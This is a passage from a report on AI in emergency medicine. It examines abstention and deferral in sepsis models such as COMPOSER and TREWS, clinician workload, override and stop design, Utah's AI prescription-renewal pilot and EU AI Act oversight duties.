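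*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when researchers applied kidney disease models to a different population, coverage fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, so they almost never abstained even though most of their answers were wrong.

Detecting a change in the data does not show how much it has reduced coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of COVID-19. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some and by more than 70% in others. Standard drift tests detected a change in all eight, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop. Hospital data may behave differently, but a hospital that detects drift should not assume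 that abstention still protects its patients.

### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" result

The best-studied medical system of this kind is COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that can return "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. Every hour, COMPOSER takes in vital signs, laboratory results and basic patient details, giving less weight to older measurements. It then compares the patient with two sets of reference examples, one with sepsis and one without. If the p-value is 0.05 or lower for both sets, the result is indeterminate. Otherwise, the model calculates the risk of sepsis.

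The 5% guarantee does not apply to COMPOSER, because its developers chose the reference examples to improve the system's performance instead of drawing them at random. In tests on past emergency department records, it rejected 14% to 16% of the hours without sepsis, about three times the rate expected from the cutoff, and 7% to 10% of the hours with sepsis. A median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis across the test groups had all of their hours with sepsis rejected, so most still had a chance of being flagged.

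At a second health system, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms per hour in the emergency department than a simpler neural network. The two models differed in other ways besides abstention, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from abstention.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. From December 2022, nurses who opened the chart of a high-risk patient saw an alert with the main reasons for the risk score. The study compared 1,152 patients who had sepsis in the first five months of alerts with 5,065 from the two years before. A statistical model used earlier trends, the season and patients' characteristics to estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

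| | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of sepsis tests and treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received the standard fluid volume within three hours | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

The estimated reduction in deaths was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. The raw fall was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The rest, more than half, comes from the statistical model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen, which is plausible because sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant reduction. The study had no comparison group from the same months and did not measure harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Giving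 more patients the standard fluid volume is not always an improvement, as the case of the woman in Nevada shows.

The study provides even less evidence about abstention, because it did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstained. The alert appeared only for scores above the threshold, so an indeterminate result apparently did not call a clinician. Abstention was meant to prevent false alarms, and staff cared for patients with indeterminate results as they would have without the software. The developers wrote in 2021 that it was not obvious how staff should treat these patients differently from those with low scores. If software were treating patients by itself, someone would have to decide how to handle indeterminate results.

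Later work in San Diego, reported by Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, used a language model to read the clinical notes whenever COMPOSER's score was uncertain, between 0.5 and 0.75. The combined system raised an alarm in that range only if the notes suggested both severe sepsis and a bacterial infection. In 754 live emergency visits, the positive predictive value rose from 25% to 58%, while sensitivity stayed at 71%. For deciding whether to send an alert, consulting a language model in uncertain cases seems better than calling a clinician, although the model can use only what has been written in the notes.

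*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compared periods before and after the change. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before the change and 18–22% after it, but the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. This study was not randomised either, and no randomised trial seems to have tested whether COMPOSER's abstentions help patients.

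### Learning to defer

A confidence rule considers only how likely the software is to be wrong. In learning to defer, the software also estimates how likely the clinician is to be wrong and hands over the patient only if the clinician would probably do better. Training minimises the average of

(1 − d) × L(software) + d × (L(clinician) + c)

Here d is 1 if the software hands the patient over to a clinician and 0 if it does not. L is the harm from each decision, which is usually greater for under-triage than for over-triage, and c is the harm from the delay and from using the clinician's time. The software should hand over a patient when the expected harm from the clinician's decision, plus c, is lower than the expected harm from its own decision.

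For example, suppose every error does the same harm and handing over a case (c) is as bad as a 3% chance of an error. For one patient, the software has a 20% chance of being wrong and the clinician 25%, so the software should keep the case even though it is very unsure. For another, the software has an 8% chance of being wrong and the clinician 2%. Adding 3% for the handover brings the clinician's total to 5%, which is still below 8%, so the clinician should decide. A rule based only on the software's confidence could hand over the first case and keep the second.

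It is hard to estimate how well clinicians would do. For treatments, past records give only a rough estimate, because they don't show what would have happened if the patient had been treated differently. Clinicians may also do better in a calm study than ten hours into a shift. According to *CRS-Triage* (2026), their decisions may even depend on how the software presents the handover. A system that learned from rested specialists would hand too many patients to tired junior doctors.

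### Language models that answer when they should ask

Language models are poor at recognising that they should not answer yet. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which almost no model noticed when missing information made a medical question unanswerable, and the models answered with full confidence. In the simulated headache consultations described earlier, models also failed to consider more possible diagnoses when they had less of the patient's history.

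Telling a model to ask more questions does not reliably help. In one study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, the instruction lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A structured interview worked better. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, AI agents that asked about symptoms systematically before naming a diagnosis produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who read the same conversations.

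These results favour putting the rule for abstaining outside the language model. For a headache, ordinary software could withhold advice until the patient says how quickly the pain peaked, and call a clinician if the patient doesn't answer. Such rules are crude and someone has to write them for each complaint, but they don't depend on the model detecting that it lacks information.

### How many handovers staff can take

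The main objection to abstention is that it gives clinicians the hardest cases at the worst time. A system can meet its statistical target and still leave most decisions to them. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), coverage was close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of the predictions included both possible outcomes and so did not distinguish between them.

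If COMPOSER had called a clinician for every indeterminate prediction, the San Diego emergency departments would have received four or five calls an hour, or about 100 a day. COMPOSER made about 158,000 hourly predictions there in roughly seven months of 2019 and 2020, or 31 an hour, and about one in seven would have been indeterminate. The actual alert in 2022 and 2023 appeared about eight times a day. Many of the calls would have concerned the same patients, so calling once per patient would reduce the number.

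Suppose one clinician does nothing but answer these calls, and each takes t minutes. With k calls an hour, the share of the clinician's time in use is u = k × t / 60. If calls arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

wait = t × u / (1 − u)

The table uses five minutes per call.

| Calls per hour | Share of clinician's time in use | Average wait |
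|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 31 | 258% | Grows until the surge ends |

Waits become long well before calls fill all of the clinician's time. An increase from 9 to 11 calls an hour adds 40 minutes to the average wait.

The last row shows a crisis in which the number of patients doubles and half of the predictions are indeterminate. The clinician can answer 12 calls an hour, so the queue grows by 19 every hour. After three hours, 57 patients are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost five hours. On the same assumptions about delay as before, a wait that long would cause about 11 extra deaths per 1,000 patients with suspected sepsis.

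A hospital can reduce the number of calls by handling each reason for abstaining differently. If a blood count is missing, the software can order one without calling a doctor. Shashikumar and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2021, with separate categories for indeterminate patients who have high or low risk scores and those with a lot of missing data. The hospital can also cap calls at, say, nine an hour and reserve them for the patients who would benefit most. In learning to defer, this means raising c, the penalty for deferring to a clinician, as staff get busier.

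A cap on calls to clinicians leaves some patients with neither a recommendation nor a clinician, so the software needs a default action for them. Repeating the blood pressure measurement and drawing blood for a lactate test are safe for almost anyone, unlike starting a large volume of fluid.

Without the software, clinicians would have to assess all of these patients, so abstention does not create this work. The danger comes from reducing staff because the software usually makes a recommendation without calling a clinician. If a hospital employed just enough clinicians for a 15% abstention rate and the rate rose to 50%, they would have more than three times as much work, even with no additional patients. The hospital therefore needs staff it can call in quickly, and it should base the number on a crisis rather than an average day.

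## Confirmation, override and staged removal of review

Even in a well-staffed hospital, clinicians will sometimes not answer a call in time. Designers must decide in advance whether the software should then wait, proceed after a delay or proceed at once. The right choice depends largely on whether the treatment is reversible.

### What happens when nobody responds

Staff can turn oxygen down within seconds, but they can't easily reverse a clot-dissolving drug. The drug can restore blood flow to the brain after a stroke caused by a clot, but it can kill a patient whose stroke is caused by a bleed. The table shows what each kind of control does for these two treatments if nobody responds.

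| Control | Oxygen for a breathless patient | Clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Oxygen stays too low | Patient gets no drug, and a clot keeps damaging the brain |
| Action after a time limit unless stopped | Oxygen rises after a short delay | Patient gets the drug unchecked |
| Action with later audit | Oxygen rises at once | Audit may find a mistake after the patient has bled |
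| Emergency stop | Device keeps adjusting the oxygen | Drug runs until the full dose is in |

For oxygen, the safer default is for the device to act at once within set limits, sound an alarm and let staff stop it. Severe lack of oxygen can injure the brain within minutes, while ten minutes of unneeded oxygen seldom does harm. But the device needs a lower oxygen target for some people with chronic lung disease, because too much oxygen can raise their carbon dioxide to dangerous levels.

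For the clot-dissolving drug, requiring a doctor's approval before treatment is safer if the doctor can respond reasonably soon. Suppose software recommends the drug for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. Prompt treatment raises each of those 900 patients' chance of a good recovery by ten percentage points, which means 90 extra recoveries. Half of the other 100 suffer a disabling or fatal bleed if they get the drug, so treating by default harms 50 people. If the software instead waits ten minutes for a doctor who catches every mistake, the delay prevents four or five of the extra recoveries, assuming that each ten minutes removes a twentieth of the benefit. Waiting remains safer until the delay approaches two hours.

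If no doctor can ever respond, waiting loses all 90 recoveries, so treating by default is better on these invented numbers. That situation should be rare, because doctors need a brain scan to rule out bleeding before they give the drug, and a hospital with a scanner can usually reach a specialist by video. An unanswered request should therefore go to a second doctor instead of automatically starting treatment.

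An emergency stop helps only with treatment that takes time to deliver. The standard regimen for alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, delivers a tenth of the dose at once and the rest over an hour. Stopping it after ten minutes withholds three quarters of the dose. Tenecteplase, a newer alternative, is given as a single injection, so an emergency stop is useless after the injection.

### TREWS and prompt confirmation

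The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins, leaves treatment to clinicians. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, describe how it works. After an alert, a doctor or another prescriber opens a page in the patient's record and confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives. The page marks the measurements that most influenced the score, and prescribers can order treatment from it. The system does not start treatment if nobody responds.

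Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters at three community and two academic hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Most such systems get responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff, according to Henry and colleagues.

These figures give a rough idea of what a one-hour time limit would do. If TREWS had started treatment whenever an hour passed without an evaluation, it would have acted on about 14,800 alerts. If 38% of those patients had sepsis, the same share as among the evaluated alerts, about 5,600 people with sepsis would have received automatic treatment, though clinicians were probably already treating many of them. About 9,200 people without sepsis would also have received it, or two to three a day at each hospital.

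In a 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, Roy Adams and colleagues monitored 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for severity of illness, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

The study cannot prove that prompt confirmation saved those lives, because clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to answer quickly. They may respond faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious or the department is quiet. Suppose confirmation has no effect, and 14% of 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 22% of 1,000 with confusing symptoms. If clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the obvious cases and 30% of the confusing ones, mortality is 16.4% among confirmed patients and 19.6%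 among the rest. This gap of 3.2 percentage points is almost as large as the study's. The adjustment removes differences that the record captures, but the record may not capture how confusing a patient's symptoms were.

Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the comparison does not show how patients would have done without TREWS. Mirugwe therefore overstates the evidence in writing that a "prospective multisite trial showed reduced sepsis mortality". *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial at one centre in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert and about 60% without it. That trial compared an alert with usual care, so it does not show whether asking for confirmation helps.

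The response rate may have been high partly because TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ failure, so clinicians could check the alert against the patient. Waiting for that sign also delays the warning. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, and many valued being able to see the patient for themselves. An emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see."

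### Changing a dose without restarting the device

A clinician who disagrees with a closed-loop device often wants to change the dose, not stop the treatment. If that means switching the controller off and on again, the patient may go without automatic control during the restart, which took 15 minutes for the ReFit system in the pig experiment. A hybrid controller accepts the manual change and continues from there. Many insulin pumps work in a similar way, with the device adjusting background insulin and the user adding doses for meals.

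The difficult moment is when the clinician hands control back, because a controller that adds up past errors still holds a total from before the manual change. In the earlier noradrenaline example, the pump was running at 17 mL/h after three cycles. Suppose a doctor raises the rate to 25 mL/h, which brings the pressure to 70 mmHg, and then returns to automatic control. With the old total, the controller would cut the rate to about 14 mL/h, and the pressure would drop to 59 mmHg. A hybrid controller first resets its total to match the doctor's 25 mL/h, a technique engineers call bumpless transfer. Its next step is 22.5 mL/h, and the pressure eases to 67.5 mmHg.

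The hybrid controller will still bring the pressure back to 65 mmHg over the next few cycles. If the doctor raised the dose because a head injury required a higher pressure, the device would gradually undo the increase. It should therefore prompt the doctor to choose whether to change the target too, which takes a few seconds. No trial in emergency patients seems to have compared hybrid controllers with ones that need a restart, so the case for hybrid controllers rests on engineering.

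### Judgment first, reasons for overrides and dose limits

Some systems require clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the software's. This is meant to reduce automation bias by giving clinicians something to compare the advice with. The Kenyan and Nigerian clinics described earlier used this order, but the Kenyan clinicians still followed some of the model's harmful advice. Neither study tested the opposite order, so it remains uncertain whether recording a judgment first helps.

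If writing down a judgment takes 20 seconds, the delay is negligible in sepsis, but in a cardiac arrest it would reduce the patient's chance of survival by about 3%.

Requiring a reason for an override can make people reconsider, but it also takes time. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an extreme version in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. In their randomised trial of 1,981 clinicians, an alert almost blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The trial ended early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. In an emergency, it would be safer if a stop command took effect at once and the software asked for the reason afterwards.

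Dose limits work even if nobody responds, and they add no delay. The usual stroke dose of alteplase is 0.9 mg per kilogram, up to 90 mg, so an 80 kg patient should get 72 mg. If somebody enters the weight in pounds (176) and the software reads it as kilograms, it will calculate 158 mg, more than double the right dose. The limit reduces this to 90 mg, which is still a 25% overdose. Dose limits like this do not protect patients who should not get the drug at all.

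### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a way to remove clinician review in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The program shows what evidence a regulator might accept before letting software prescribe alone, although it does not cover emergency care.

In the first phase of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the software issues them, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the third, doctors check a random sample of 5% to 10%. Healthesystems gives the size of the early phases as 250 patients and then 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill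 pilot program in Utah* differs from the Utah division on the second phase, describing it as a check of 10% of cases. Reviewing every renewal would give doctors a chance to correct each mistake within days, but a 10% sample would miss nine in ten mistakes.

The state published results for the first five months in May. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
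|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 720 (72%) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Escalate to a doctor | 280 (28%) | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

When the first doctor wanted more information about a renewal, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favored the software because renewals the first doctor approved got no second review, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the chatbot had gathered, so they would probably not have known about a new symptom if the chatbot had failed to ask about it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

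The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses. Finding no serious errors in 250 patients would be reassuring only about common errors, because by the rule of three used earlier for language models, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Finding none in all 1,250 patients from the first two phases would lower that limit to 0.24%.

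Random sampling finds rare errors slowly. If doctors check 5% of prescription renewals, about 20 harmful ones will go out for each one they find. This may be tolerable for a 90-day supply of a blood pressure drug, since a patient can call about side effects and a doctor can stop the drug. A clot-dissolving drug given in error could kill the patient before a doctor audits the case.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. They said they had learned of it only after it began and that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for the first phase. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that staged removal makes human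 review episodic instead of continuous.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did propose tighter rules in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It recommended removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. The chatbot would have to ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was positive. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

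The same memo explains why results from renewals do not carry over to emergencies. Emergency doctors often lack a patient's full record, but they partly make up for it by examining the patient and watching vital signs. Emergency software without clinician review would lose much of that information. A renewal also continues a drug the patient has already taken, while most emergency treatment is new.

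After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its 12-month agreement dates from 6 January 2026 and will expire in early January 2027 unless the state extends it. In October Utah also approved software from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne treatment, again with three stages of physician review, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Two other new pilots cover refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

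### Who may license software to prescribe

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical technology and the states regulate doctors. Doctronic's executives regard their software as practising medicine, which would put it under state regulation. Some experts think the FDA should regulate it because it directly affects treatment. The executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

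Doctronic's position looks weakest for the later phases. The exemption for decision-support software depends on independent review, but in the third phase most renewals take effect without a professional seeing them first. The FDA's inaction therefore leaves Utah as the main check on the software. The FDA would have even more reason to intervene in emergency treatment, given its rule on time-critical decisions.

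Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah is considering a similar model, which the state describes in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to its licensing board. The FDA would evaluate the software's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would continue to enforce standards afterwards.

A licence would make it clearer who can discipline or remove a failing system. However, a doctor's licence assumes that the person who passed the examination is the one treating patients, whereas a software company can replace its model overnight. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which vendors may change a tool substantially after its approval without the same scrutiny. A licence for emergency software should therefore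 cover one version and one list of treatments, and a major update should require another full review.

### Oversight duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

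The Act does not require a clinician to approve each triage decision, so software could rank patients by itself as long as somebody could intervene. The safe state depends on the system. If a hospital stops triage software, nurses can go back to sorting patients themselves. To halt safely, a noradrenaline pump would have to switch to the fallback rate described earlier.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the oversight duties do not yet bind hospitals or providers in December 2026. EU medical device law still applies to software that qualifies as a device.

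### Who can really use an override

An override protects a patient only if somebody nearby notices the problem, knows what to do and has the authority to do it. Even the experienced nurse in Nevada needed a physician to back him. A newly qualified nurse on a night shift might have recognised the catheter but followed the charge nurse's instruction.

Untrained users can also make things worse. Defibrillator users, for example, stopped more correct shocks than wrong ones. A simple instruction such as "stand clear" may be more useful to a bystander than a choice about treatment. A remote clinician can help when the connection works, but may not be able to see what is wrong with the patient.

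Trained staff can lose their skills as software takes over more of the work. If a nurse used to make 20 decisions a month about suspected sepsis and software now handles 95% of them, the nurse makes one a month. Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians, several of whom worried about this. One had seen colleagues "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing".

Some evidence from outside emergency care supports the worry that doctors lose skill when they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients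 may explain part of the drop.

Hospitals can test whether an override works by staging a fault during a night shift and timing how long staff take to notice it and respond correctly. If staff take 15 minutes but the patient could be in danger after five, the hospital should choose the software's default as if nobody were there to override it. To keep their skills fresh, clinicians could handle a random share of cases without seeing the software's advice. The random alerts suggested earlier for keeping hospital records independent could also serve this purpose.
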